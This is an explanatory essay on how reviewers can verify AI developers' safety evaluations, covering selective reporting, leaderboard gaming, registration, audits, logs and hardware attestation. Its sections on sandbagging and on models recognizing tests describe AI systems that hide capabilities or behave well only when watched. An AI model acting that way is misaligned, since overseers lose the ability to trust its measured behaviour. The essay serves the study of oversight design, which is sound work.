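The announcement made the restriction public. The short account by Guerreiro and colleagues gives no number of users, no count of incidents and no rule for deciding when wider release would be safe, so readers can't tell from it whether the release was the right size or whether its results would have convinced a sceptic. To rely on the next release of this kind, a reviewer would have to settle the choice of users, the definition of an incident and access to the logs before the first customer signed in.

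## Repeated tests and selective reporting

A reviewer who sets the terms of a test in advance still needs to know how many times the developer ran it. Suppose an unsafe version of Heron has a 5% chance of passing. The probability that it fails ten independent attempts is 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 60%, so it has about a 40% chance of passing at least once. If the developer reports only the pass, the reviewer sees a result that appears to have had only a 5% chance of occurring if the system were unsafe.

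### What one reported pass is worth

The table assumes that half of all systems are unsafe, that a safe system passes 80% of the time, and that the developer reports a pass if it ever gets one.

| Attempts | Chance that an unsafe system passes at least once | Chance that a system with a reported pass is safe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 94% |
| 5 | 23% | 82% |
| 10 | 40% | 71% |
| 20 | 64% | 61% |
| 50 | 92% | 52% |

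After 50 independent attempts, a pass gives the reviewer almost no new information. Real attempts are rarely independent, because a model that reliably fails a question will fail it again. They are closer to independent when the developer changes something each time, such as the instructions, the choice of questions or the training.

*The face value of arguments with and without manipulation* (Felgenhauer and Xu, 2021) explains that a reviewer can work out the number of attempts in models where the developer fixes that number in advance. Disclosure then unravels, as it does with Grossman's box of apples. If the developer instead decides after each result whether to try again, the reviewer generally can't tell whether a pass came on the first attempt or the fortieth, even if it knows the developer's plan.

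The reviewer also cannot rely on cost to limit the number of attempts. The c/V rule would still deter a developer that had to pay the full $15 million for every attempt on Heron. But once the developer has built the test, repeating it might cost only $100,000 in computing time. To deter a developer for whom approval is worth $3 billion, the test could then pass no more than one in 30,000 unsafe systems.

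### Drug trials from one phase to the next

Outsiders can't see how many AI tests go unreported, but drug companies post trial results to a public registry, ClinicalTrials.gov. *P-hacking in clinical trials and how incentives shape the distribution of results* (Adda, Decker and Ottaviani, 2020) uses this registry to study whether companies report truthfully as a drug moves from one stage to the next, and provides the best direct evidence on the question.

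The study covered 12,621 p-values from 4,977 phase II and phase III trials. Phase II trials typically test a drug on a small number of patients. Phase III trials are larger and matter most for approval. A p-value is the chance of seeing a result at least as strong as the one observed if the drug made no difference. Researchers usually call a result significant if this chance is below 5%. The study concentrated on primary outcomes, the main measures of a trial's success.

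Adda and colleagues first checked the registry for a cluster of results that had only just reached significance, which would suggest that companies were turning near misses into significant results. They found no such cluster, although other researchers have found them in academic journals.

They then ran a discontinuity test. If companies report everything, the number of results should change smoothly across the 5% threshold as the evidence gets stronger. If companies hide some failures, results will be missing on only one side of the threshold, which creates a jump. Phase II results showed no jump for any type of sponsor. Phase III results from industry jumped at the threshold, but the jump was statistically significant only for small companies, defined as those outside the top ten by revenue. The excess of significant results also continued well beyond the threshold, as one would expect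 if companies were hiding failures.

The third comparison was between phases. Universities and public bodies got significant results about 35% of the time in both phases. Companies got them 46% of the time in phase II and 71% in phase III. This looks suspicious, but companies also drop weak drugs after phase II. Suppose 45 of 100 drugs do well in phase II, and the company continues with 60% of those and 20% of the others. That sends 27 strong drugs and 11 weak ones to phase III. If each drug repeats its earlier result, 71% will succeed, and the company will have hidden nothing. (The 100 drugs are an illustration.)

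Dropping weak drugs early is an honest form of selection. It saves money, spares patients from trials of drugs that probably don't work, and still produces a new result for every drug that continues. To measure the effect of this selection, Adda and colleagues read the phase II protocols one by one and looked for later trials of the same drug for the same condition. They used these to estimate how likely a company was to continue after a given phase II result, and then how often its phase III trials should succeed if it reported everything.

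| Sponsor | Rise in significant results from phase II to phase III | Share explained by dropping weak drugs | Unexplained rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten largest companies | 21.9 percentage points | 85% | 3.4 points |
| All other companies | 25.8 percentage points | 29% | 18.4 points |

Chance could easily explain the 3.4 points but not the 18.4. The contrast between large and small companies held up under 56 ways of dividing them. Small companies continued with weak drugs more often, so honest selection explains less of their success.

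The unexplained part isn't proof of concealment. The prediction is based on the assumption that a drug's evidence will be about as strong in phase III as in a similar phase II trial. Larger trials make real effects easier to detect, which would raise the success rate without any concealment, while lucky phase II results tend to fade, which would lower it. But these effects should apply to large companies too, and the jump at 5% appears among the same small companies. There is no such jump for secondary outcomes, which matter less for approval.

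Adda and colleagues suggest that small drug companies have more to gain from misreporting and less reputation to lose. A leading AI developer has a reputation to protect, like a large drug company, but it may also depend on a single product, like a small one. It also has no public registry in which to report its tests. The drug results are therefore no reason to expect AI developers to be as open as the ten largest drug companies.

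### Approving a product when failures stay hidden

In Malladi (2020), *Judged in Hindsight*, a company can hide its failures but can't fake successes. It can therefore buy a success by running trials until one succeeds. If each trial costs k and succeeds with probability q, a success costs k/q on average.

Suppose each attempt costs $1 million. An unsafe Heron that passes 5% of the time costs $20 million per pass on average, so a developer with $3 billion at stake can afford 150 passes. A small company has a safe, specialized model that is worth $20 million and passes 80% of the time. Each pass costs it $1.25 million on average, so it can afford 16. Requiring 20 passes would therefore exclude the safe model and admit Heron. The number of passes a developer can afford depends on the value of approval relative to the cost per pass, so an unsafe system can produce more passes than a safe one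 if its approval is worth enough.

Malladi's regulator doesn't know how likely the different kinds of product are and expects critics to judge its decision in hindsight, so it tries to minimize its largest possible regret, the gap between the outcome of its decision and the best possible outcome. Suppose a system would bring a benefit of 30 if it is good and a harm of 70 if it is bad. Full approval could lead to a regret of 70 and refusal to a regret of 30, but releasing the system to 30% of the market limits the regret to 21 whether the system is good or bad. In the full model, companies that show more successes get a larger share of the market, and this does better than any single cutoff.

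Partial approval offers little help with catastrophic risks. If the harm were 7,000 instead of 70, the best share would fall to 0.4%, which is nearly a refusal. Malladi also found that a regulator gains nothing from partial approval if it can assign probabilities to the different kinds of product. Partial approval is meant to limit blame, whereas the limited releases discussed earlier were meant to produce information.

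### How a higher bar can lead to faking

If a reviewer suspects repeated attempts, using a stricter test can backfire when the developer is also able to fake a result. Felgenhauer and Xu show this for a researcher trying to publish a surprising finding, but the same reasoning applies to a developer seeking approval for an AI system.

Suppose everyone thinks there is a 30% chance that Heron is safe. Approval is worth 1 to the developer whether Heron is safe or not. An honest test costs 0.1, and faking one costs 0.75, mostly in expected penalties. In the simplest version of the model, the developer chooses between running one test and faking the result.

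With a test that gives the right answer 80% of the time, Heron passes 38% of the time, counting both correct and lucky passes. Testing is then worth 0.28 to the developer and faking 0.25, so the developer tests. If the reviewer requires 95% accuracy, the chance of passing falls to 32% and testing is worth only 0.22. The developer now does better by faking, because the stricter test allows fewer lucky passes but doesn't make faking harder.

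A higher bar can also have the opposite effect. It reduces repeated private testing because each failure is stronger evidence that the next attempt will fail too. Some developers then switch from faking to testing. Felgenhauer and Xu mainly conclude that the bar should be no higher for methods that are easy to manipulate than for those that are hard to manipulate. In the example, the best accuracy to require is 87.5%, but it would be 100% if faking were impossible.

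Lowering the approval standard is unattractive for a dangerous system. At 95% accuracy, either raising the cost of faking from 0.75 to 0.80 or halving the cost of an honest test would make honest testing worthwhile again.

### Private testing on a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena is a website that ranks AI models by popular vote. A user enters a request, two anonymous models answer, and the user picks the better answer. The rankings measure what people like, not safety, but a high rank is valuable publicity. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some companies privately tested many versions of a model on the site before choosing one to release. Several of these researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

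"The Leaderboard Illusion" covers about two million votes and 243 models on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes. It reports that in early 2025 Meta tested 27 private versions, all shortly before its Llama 4 release, and Google tested ten. Including those on a separate leaderboard for images, Meta's total was 43. The paper found no private versions from academic laboratories. The scores of versions that a company didn't release stayed private.

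To find out how much this might help, Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names. The two copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

The site's operator, LMArena, disputed much of this. *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* stated that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any company could enter as many versions as capacity allowed. It also pointed out that the scores of the identical copies were within each other's margins of error. This is true, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a company that enters many copies and keeps the best score benefits from that kind of error.

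The size of the gain is harder to settle. Simulations by Singh and colleagues showed a gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions and about 50 points from testing twenty. LMArena replied that such figures depend on how much the simulated versions differ, and that the researchers had chosen this amount arbitrarily. LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks as new votes arrive.

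A rough calculation gives a figure between these. The identical copies had margins of error of about 20 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 10. The best of 27 scores is on average two standard deviations too high, so a company entering 27 identical copies would gain about 20 points. That would have been enough to overtake several competitors. If the versions differed, the gain would be larger, but part of it would be deserved because the company would be releasing a better model.

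LMArena defended private testing as a way for companies to find their best models. This resembles the honest selection in drug trials, except that a drug company that drops its weak drugs has to run a new trial on those it keeps. LMArena instead counted votes from the private tests towards the published leaderboard score.

LMArena promised to mark a score as provisional until it had 2,000 new votes if the company had tested more than ten versions at once, so a company could avoid the label by testing exactly ten. Singh and colleagues wanted LMArena to limit how many versions a company could test at once, for example to three, and to publish every score. The software developer Simon Willison was disappointed that LMArena's first response on social media ignored the point he found most interesting, that companies could enter dozens of models and quietly withdraw all but the best.

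### Registering tests and reporting every run

To register a test, the developer tells the reviewer in advance which version it will test, how it will run the test and what counts as a pass. The reviewer can then see if a result is missing. AI developers test their models constantly during training, so registering every test would be impractical, but a reviewer could sensibly require registration for tests that will count at a gate.

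A fixed plan can waste money when early results have already settled the question. Adusumilli and Vemulapati (2026), in *Designing persuasive experiments*, propose letting the company design its own trial, including the stopping rule, and having the regulator approve any design whose expected benefit to the public is high enough. Without such a requirement, a company would stop as soon as its product looked barely good enough. In a simulation based on past drug trials, their designs needed over 48% fewer patients than conventional trials with the same public benefit. The company and the regulator must agree on the odds before the trial, which would be difficult for a new kind of AI system.

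Companies can undermine trial registration by not reporting results. Malladi cites 2016 figures showing that companies and other sponsors had reported the results of only 13% of US trials on time and had still not reported 38% after five years. The law allowed fines of $10,000 a day, but the government had never imposed one.

A vague plan is another way around the rule. *The psychology of experimental psychologists* gives the example of a study with four measures, each with a 5% chance of a false positive. The chance of at least one false positive is 18.5%, and researchers can raise it by dropping awkward data or dividing the sample into groups. The registered plan therefore has to specify the measure and the analysis as well as the test.

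Private rehearsal is probably the most serious problem for AI. A drug company can't secretly rehearse a large trial, because it needs hospitals and patients. Heron's developer could run the test overnight on its own computers and register it only after Heron had passed.

If the developer had to report every run, including rehearsals, the reviewer could allow for the number of attempts. But the rule would create a lot of paperwork about runs that crashed or used the wrong settings, and it might discourage testing, as other disclosure rules can. A developer could also evade it by calling a failed test a software check, or by testing a nearly identical model under another name. Automatic records of every computing job would make both evasions harder, provided the developer couldn't edit them.

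### Fresh questions and a limit on attempts

Suppose a developer has 20 versions of Heron, each of which handles 80% of dangerous requests safely. On a test of 100 requests, a version's score will typically be off by about four points. The highest-scoring version will get about 87 by luck. If the reviewer then tests that version on 100 new requests, its expected score is 80.

Using new questions at each gate removes most of the benefit of choosing the version that scored highest by luck, and of practicing on the old questions. But experts have to write the questions, and few people can write good ones on subjects such as pathogens. Scores from different gates also become harder to compare, since one set of questions may be easier than another.

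A developer that has seen a test's questions can train its model on them. Singh and colleagues note that companies running their own models on Chatbot Arena can collect every request those models receive. In their experiment, increasing the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70% raised its win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the model improved little on other tasks. LMArena objected that the related test was a fixed set of 500 questions graded by an AI model, not the leaderboard itself. The result is still a warning for safety reviewers, because a developer could train a model on the style of a safety test without making it much safer. A reviewer can reduce this risk by running the test on computers that the developer can't monitor.

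The reviewer could also limit the number of attempts. If an unsafe system has a 5% chance of passing each attempt and a safe system has an 80% chance, allowing three attempts raises those chances to 14% and 99%. To keep the unsafe system's overall chance at 5%, the reviewer would need a test that it passes no more than 1.7% of the time, and a stricter test will usually fail more safe systems too. A developer could evade the limit by making a trivial change to a system and submitting it as a new one.

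Sequential error control allows further attempts but limits the total risk of passing an unsafe system. In its simplest form, the reviewer allows a 2.5% error rate on the first attempt and halves it for each later one, so the total can't exceed 5% however often the developer tries. The drawback is that a developer that has fixed a problem after four failures then faces a test so strict that it passes only 0.16% of unsafe systems.

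A running e-value, the kind of score that Bates and colleagues used for their licences, is more flexible. If a safe system passes 80% of the time and an unsafe one 5%, each pass multiplies the score by 16 and each failure multiplies it by 0.21. The score starts at 1, and the reviewer approves the system when it reaches 20. An unsafe system has at most a one-in-20 chance of ever reaching that score, no matter when the developer stops testing. Two passes give a score of 256, and a failure followed by two passes gives 54. The guarantee fails if the developer leaves out failures, so the reviewer needs a complete record of the attempts.

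### Drift through successive updates

Developers update learned systems often, and fully reviewing every update would be slow. In *Approval Policies for Modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Jean Feng, Scott Emerson and Noah Simon (2021) studied rules for approving updates automatically. They were concerned about bio-creep, a term from drug research for a gradual decline in the standard of treatment. A trial may only have to show that a new drug isn't much worse than the existing one, so the standard can decline if each new drug is compared with a slightly worse one.

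Suppose Heron refuses 95% of dangerous requests, and each monthly update may refuse up to one percentage point fewer than the version it replaces. After a year, Heron could refuse only 83%, although every update followed the rule. Comparing each update with the original version instead would limit the total decline to one point. Measuring such a small decline requires large tests, because even with 4,000 requests to each version, a one-point difference is only about twice the standard error.

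Even with a fixed comparison, repeated attempts can get a harmful update approved. If a developer proposes 12 harmful updates and each has a 5% chance of approval, there is a 46% chance that at least one will be approved. Feng, Emerson and Simon therefore designed two policies that limit bad approvals over the whole series, one by their number and the other by their share of all approvals. In simulations, bio-creep occurred regularly under simpler policies without such a limit, while the two new policies controlled bad approvals without blocking many useful updates.

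Their guarantees assume that the population and the source of data stay the same. This assumption is more realistic for software that reads medical scans than for Heron, whose users keep finding new uses for it. An update could also improve Heron's average score but make it worse at refusing one kind of dangerous request, so the reviewer would need a separate limit for each serious risk. A developer that had used up its allowance could rename the next update Heron 2 and ask for a new baseline. The reviewer could refuse unless Heron 2 first passed a full review with new questions.

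## Evidence that is hard for a developer to shade

A developer that has to report every attempt can no longer hide its failures, but there are some tests it would like to fail. A high score on a test of hacking would bring Heron restrictions or a refusal. If Heron completes 40 of 100 hacking tasks, the reviewer can be confident that it can hack, since a weak system couldn't have completed them. (The main exception is a test whose answers have leaked into the training data.)

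Economists call evidence hard if someone can withhold it but not fake it. A high score on a dangerous task is hard evidence that a system is capable. Anyone can produce a low score by testing badly, so a low score isn't hard evidence that the system is harmless.

A sloppy trial of whether a drug works will often miss a real benefit, which hurts the company that ran it. An AI developer, by contrast, gains from a sloppy test for danger, because the test misses the danger. Tests of safeguards have the same weakness, although approval there requires a high score rather than a low one. A developer can easily get a high refusal score by training the system on the test's wording, so a low score is more convincing evidence than a high one.

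Suppose the reviewer initially sees a 50% chance that Heron is dangerous at hacking. A harmless Heron always scores low. A dangerous one scores low 5% of the time on a thorough test and 60% of the time on a cursory one. After a low score, the chance that Heron is dangerous is about 5% if the test was thorough and 38% if it was cursory. A reviewer who thinks the two kinds of test equally likely would put the chance at about 25%, which is too high for most gates. The reviewer therefore needs evidence of how thorough the test was, as well as the score.

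### Evidence of effort

*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers describe AI capabilities, argues that a claim about what a model can do applies only to the configuration tested unless it reports the elicitation used. A reviewer can set a minimum standard for elicitation, so that a low score at least means Heron failed a serious test.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) sets such a minimum for general-purpose AI. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as a voluntary tool for complying with the AI Act. Companies that sign it promise to use state-of-the-art elicitation, including extra computing time, tools and further training. Their elicitation must at least match what the relevant misusers could do, and they must give the model the tools it will have in normal use.

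The Code's minimum for elicitation gives no figures for the attackers' number, time or budget, so a developer can assume weak attackers and test accordingly. The Code's security rules do give such figures for one class of attacker, which they describe as roughly ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million.

Under the Code, low benchmark scores can also help a company avoid outside evaluation. A company can skip this evaluation if its new model is no riskier than an earlier one that it has already found acceptable. As part of the proof, it must show that the new model scores no higher than the earlier one on a set of light-weight benchmarks. The company must also foresee no new kind of risk and know of no relevant difference between the models, but what it foresees and knows depends on how hard it looked.

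There is no settled answer to how much effort testers should put into improving the model. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) aims to roughly match the effort of a motivated bad actor. It concedes that some further improvement is always possible, so testers have no clear place to stop. It rejects going beyond the attacker's likely effort as probably too conservative. Some extra effort still seems justified for a gate that guards against catastrophe, because testers can only guess what attackers will try.

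Outsiders have begun to grade companies on effort. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company's framework 75% for its argument that the company's elicitation would match that of attackers. The framework listed good techniques but didn't state what resources it assumed attackers had, or how much computing power the company would use for further training. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared the Code's requirement with what eight companies had reported about their own tests. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) offers a checklist for reports on chemical and biological risks, in which each item earns a full point, half a point or nothing. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied it to three companies' reports from spring 2025 and looked for concrete improvements.

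These grades measure how well a company describes its effort, so a weak test could get a high grade if the company describes it well. A reviewer would learn more from scores at several levels of effort. Suppose Heron completes 14 tasks with one attempt at each, 27 with five attempts and 38 with twenty. The score is still rising at twenty attempts, so an attacker who makes a hundred will probably do better. Scores of 14, 16 and 16 would suggest that further attempts add little, although better tools might still raise the score.

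The reviewer could also test the developer's testers by giving them 20 models with an ability hidden behind a password and counting how often they recover it. If they succeed with 18, the reviewer can roughly estimate that they miss such an ability, and so score the model too low, 10% of the time. With so few models, the true rate could be over 25%. A deliberately hidden ability may also be harder or easier to recover than one that testers have overlooked.

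### An AI system that holds back

*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) considers the case where the AI system itself, rather than the developer, has a reason to produce a low score. A system might underperform on a test, which researchers call sandbagging, if a low score would give it more freedom. The argument requires only that the system behave consistently, as if it preferred some outcomes to others, whether or not it wants things as people do.

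They assume that an AI system can hide capabilities it has but can't fake ones it lacks. The reviewer announces in advance what the system will be allowed to do after each possible test result.

In their example, the right action in each situation has a size between 0 and 1, such as the share of a budget to spend. The system can identify the right size, but its objective favors exceeding it by a fixed amount, called its bias. Its capability is the largest action it can take. The reviewer doesn't see the situation and can only cap the size of the action. A tight cap limits overspending but also blocks large actions when they are needed. The best cap is 1 minus the bias, or the system's capability if that is lower.

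Suppose first that more capable systems are better aligned, meaning that they have less bias. A system with capability 0.8 has a bias of 0.18, and one with capability 1.0 has a bias of 0.10. The best cap is 0.80 for the weaker system and 0.90 for the stronger one. The stronger system would get a tighter cap if it pretended to be the weaker one, and the weaker one can't pass the harder test. The reviewer can therefore set permissions by test results and do as well as if it knew each system's capability and bias.

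Now suppose that more capable systems are worse aligned, so the weaker system has a bias of 0.22 and the stronger one 0.30. The best caps are then 0.78 for the weaker system and 0.70 for the stronger one. If the reviewer offers these, the stronger system will deliberately score like the weaker one and get 0.78. Any rule that gives more freedom for a lower score has this flaw. Bergemann and colleagues prove that the reviewer can do no better than one cap for all systems, whatever their scores. If capabilities are spread evenly from 0.5 to 1 and bias follows the same pattern, the best single cap is about 0.75, which is a little too tight for the weaker system and too loose for the stronger one.

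| Relation between capability and alignment | Best cap at capability 0.8 | Best cap at capability 1.0 | Use of test results |
|---|---|---|---|
| More capable systems are better aligned | 0.80 | 0.90 | Sets permissions with no loss |
| More capable systems are worse aligned | 0.78 | 0.70 | None, and one cap of about 0.75 is best |

Alignment may also worsen as systems become more capable and then improve among the most capable ones. In that case, the best rule treats systems of middling capability the same and gives more freedom to those that can prove they are among the most capable.

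Bergemann and colleagues call the example deliberately stylized. It assumes that the reviewer knows how bias changes with capability, which is one of the hardest open questions in the field. It also assumes that concealment always works, though they note that adding a little noise to a model may expose some hidden ability. Still, the second case is uncomfortably close to current practice. AI companies' safety policies generally require stronger safeguards when a model scores high on a test of dangerous capabilities, so a system that acted as if it wanted fewer restrictions would have a reason to score low.

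They don't model the developer, so applying the result to one is an inference. Heron's developer has the same one-sided power, since it can make a capable model look weak by testing lazily but can't make a weak model look capable. If low scores lead to lighter safeguards, developers of capable models will tend to produce low scores. The reviewer might then do just as well by requiring the same safeguards for every model above a certain amount of training computation, which outsiders can check more easily than capability. The inference is weaker than the original result because a reviewer can inspect how hard the developer tested and punish it for testing too little. Developers would also object, with some justification, that a uniform rule burdens weak models.

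### Models that recognize tests

A model can hold back in a test only if it can tell that it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) found that twelve language models could often tell. Given one conversation from a test and one from real use, the models would rank the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In each of the three families of closed commercial models, the newest model did best. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that six models with public weights also distinguished test requests from ordinary ones internally, whether or not they mentioned it.

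Li and colleagues measured only whether models can recognize a test, not whether they act on that recognition. They treat their figures as an upper limit because they asked the models directly, but that limit holds only if the models answered honestly, which nobody has checked. Their examples of real use came from public collections, which may not resemble any one company's traffic. Recognition can bias a result in either direction, since a model might behave well because it knows it is being tested, or badly because it has worked out that nothing in the test is real.

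This means that even a sincere developer's truthful report can be wrong. Suppose there is a 20% chance that Heron is unsafe, and a test catches 90% of unsafe systems that behave normally. A clean result lowers the chance to 2.4% if all unsafe systems behave normally during the test, but only to 12% if half of them would recognize the test and behave well. In the second case, a developer that believes the 2.4% figure could disclose everything it has and still understate the risk by a factor of about five.

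Li and colleagues recommend that developers report how recognizable each test is alongside its results, so that a safety case can account for it. A reviewer could reasonably give less weight to good behaviour on a test that Heron recognizes nine times out of ten. High scores on dangerous tasks remain just as informative, because recognizing a test doesn't give a model abilities it lacks. Records from a limited release also become more valuable because they involve real users.

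### Tests that the reviewer runs

The simplest way to check a developer's effort is to repeat its work. If the developer has shaded five of 100 reported results, a reviewer who reruns five tests at random has a 23% chance of picking at least one shaded result. In the earlier example of the honesty condition, reporting was worthwhile for the developer only if the chance of detection was at least 20%, so five reruns would be just enough, provided that each rerun reveals any shading. If the developer has shaded only one result, the reviewer has to rerun 20 tests to reach a 20% chance. It makes sense to concentrate reruns on the few low scores that the approval depends on.

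An evaluator who reruns a test needs enough access to the model for the result to be reliable. If Heron refuses to attempt a hacking task because of its safety training, it will score low even if it is capable of the task. The European Commission's Code therefore calls for giving evaluators the version with the fewest safeguards and, where appropriate, access to the model's written reasoning and internal signals. It suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, which is little time to match an attacker who may have months.

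*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines four levels of outside review, which differ in access, length and cost. It stresses that the cost figures are loose estimates.

| Level | Length and estimated cost | What it can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Usually a few weeks; $300,000 to $600,000 | Dangerous abilities that appear under standard tests | Abilities that need skilled elicitation, and any deliberate concealment |
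| 2 | Months; $1 million or more | Carelessness and selective reporting of good results | Secret training runs and long-running concealment |
| 3 | Several years; several million dollars a year | Most concealment, and large undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| 4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

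At the first level, the reviewer still relies heavily on the company's word. Brundage and colleagues recommend this level for frontier developers in general and the second level as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. In January 2026, they considered the third very difficult and the fourth infeasible. Cost is a poor reason to stop at the first level, since a $1 million review is about 0.03% of the $3 billion that Heron's approval is worth, though it would be 5% for a specialized model worth $20 million.

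### Tests that the developer can't see

Test questions are no longer fresh once the reviewer has run them on the developer's computers, and they may also show the developer which subjects the reviewer neglects. The Code forbids companies to store or analyse outside evaluators' inputs to a model, or its outputs, without the evaluators' permission. An evaluator has little chance of noticing a breach, so Brundage and colleagues want a secure test environment that the company can't observe. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried one, but only with small systems that weren't in commercial use.

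Keeping test questions secret from the developer makes it harder to elicit a model's best work. The developer's engineers know best how to get good work out of Heron, and are the most likely to notice that a software bug has lowered its score. A reviewer who excludes them may get a score that is independent but too low. One compromise is to let the engineers help with a practice set, then run a secret set of the same kind without them. If Heron does much worse on the secret set, the reviewer has to find out whether the engineers had trained it on the practice set or the secret set was harder.

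Hidden tests also do little about recognition by the model itself. Keeping the questions from the developer doesn't make them look like ordinary use.

### Logs and earlier versions

Logs record what the developer did before the reviewer arrived. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) recommended standards for such audit trails in safety-critical systems. They cautioned that some important claims can't be checked, and that checking claims doesn't by itself give developers a reason to behave well.

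A reviewer with a sample of the testing logs can see how many attempts Heron had, which tools it used and whether the report left out worse runs. A refusal to hand over logs is also informative, because a developer can hardly claim to have trained a frontier model without keeping records, though it can explain a missing test by saying it never ran it. Brundage and colleagues (2026) want auditors to draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without good reason. This restores some of the pressure to disclose that Grossman and Milgrom described, because the reviewer knows the evidence exists.

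Earlier versions of the model are useful for a similar reason. Suppose a version of Heron saved three-quarters of the way through training completes 40 hacking tasks, and the finished one completes 14 under the same conditions. Models don't usually lose that much ability by accident. Safety training may have made Heron refuse the tasks, which is legitimate, or somebody may have tuned it to fail them. Either way, an attacker may still be able to recover the ability, and the reviewer knows to investigate it further. A developer can defeat this comparison by keeping the dangerous ability out of every version it saves for review, but it would have to plan that months ahead.

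A company can leave whole projects out of its logs, so the reviewer may also want an account of how the company used its computing power. Such an account is better for detecting hidden training than hidden tests. Suppose a company uses 10<sup>27</sup> operations in a year and its account is accurate to within 1%. Up to 10<sup>25</sup> operations could then be unexplained. If Heron took 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, that is too few to train another. But a model with a trillion parameters could use them to process about five trillion words or word fragments, far more than a developer needs to rehearse a safety test in private.

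### Proof that the tested version is the released one

All of this evidence concerns the version the reviewer saw. A developer could release a different one by mistake or because it sells better. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) points out that tests of a model's behaviour can't establish that the company is serving the expected version.

They can still catch many differences. If the released Heron behaves differently on one request in 200, a reviewer who sends 1,000 suitable requests to both versions has a 99% chance of seeing at least one difference. Language models vary their answers from one run to the next, so in practice the reviewer needs more requests and some statistical analysis. If the difference appears only after a rare password, the reviewer will almost certainly miss it.

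Cryptography offers a stronger check. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file, and practically any change to the file changes the hash. The reviewer can record the hash of the Heron it tested, but it still needs proof that the company's computers are running that file. Some processors can supply this proof through remote attestation, which *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes. The processor runs software in a sealed area that the computer's owner can't read, and signs a statement of what it loaded there. The signature depends on a key from the manufacturer. The statement includes a fresh challenge from the person asking, so the owner can't reuse an old statement.

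In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built a working version for AI tests. The developer sends its encrypted model to the sealed area and the auditor sends its encrypted questions, so neither sees the other's material. The processor runs the test and signs a record that ties the result to the fingerprints of the model and the test. When the model later serves customers, it runs in a sealed area that rejects any model with a different fingerprint, and each answer can carry a proof that it came from the tested model.

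Producing 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) cost $5.80 in the sealed area, $2.61 on an ordinary processor and $0.12 on a graphics chip, the usual hardware for AI. The sealed area therefore cost nearly 50 times as much as the graphics chip, and it was about 110 times slower. Schnabl and colleagues summarize the penalty against graphics chips as 21.7 times, but that figure compares the ordinary processor with the graphics chip. They expect a version built on suitable graphics chips to reduce the overhead to about five times. Even a 50-fold cost may be affordable for a safety test, but it is too high for serving millions of customers.

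Their prototype also had to use a compressed version of a small model, which answered 51.4% of general-knowledge questions correctly, while the uncompressed version answered 58.9%. Compression probably accounts for part of the gap. The same loss on a test of dangerous capability would make a model look safer than the version customers get. Proving that the compressed file came from the full one wouldn't correct for this loss, so the reviewer should insist on testing the full model. That was difficult in 2025, when a model too large for one chip didn't fit in a sealed area.

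Even a perfect fingerprint match requires trust in the maker of the hardware, and it doesn't make a weak test stronger. Heron's filters, instructions and tools can change while the model's file stays the same, so the fingerprints have to cover these as well. Every update then needs a new fingerprint and a decision about how much of the old evidence still applies.

### Evidence for each stage

The right evidence for a gate depends on what exists by then and on how much harm a mistake would cause. No single kind of evidence is enough at any stage.

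| Stage | Evidence that suits it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Computing plans, an agreed minimum of elicitation, and logs showing how accurate the developer's last forecasts were | Almost everything about the new model's behaviour |
| Internal use | Scores at several levels of effort, saved earlier versions, and a sample of test logs | Projects missing from the logs, and abilities that nobody tested for |
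| Limited release | Reviewer-run tests with secret questions on the least restricted version, with a measure of how recognizable each test is | Good behaviour that lasts only while the model recognizes a test |
| General release | Usage logs from the limited release, and reruns on the exact version for sale with its fingerprint on record | Rare harms, and uses that the limited release didn't include |
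| After release | Fingerprint checks where the hardware allows them, repeated comparisons of behaviour elsewhere, and a review of every change to filters or tools | Differences that appear only after a rare trigger, and harm that the records don't capture |

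## Who checks the developer, and who pays the checker

Reruns, secret questions and log inspections all require someone outside the company. In most industries, the company being audited hires the auditor, and an auditor that depends on that company for its next contract has a reason to slant its report in the company's favor. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from factories in western India.

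### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, a heavily industrial state. Since 1996 the state had required its dirtier factories to submit a yearly audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, measure pollutants in the air and waste water, and report to the plant and the regulator. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 to carry out. Many auditors were evidently selling reports without taking all the measurements.

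The written rules were strict. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and let each team audit at most 15 plants a year. No audit firm could serve the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its certificate.

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers left 240 under the old system and randomly moved 233 to a new one, which had four parts:

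- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover real measurements and a small profit.
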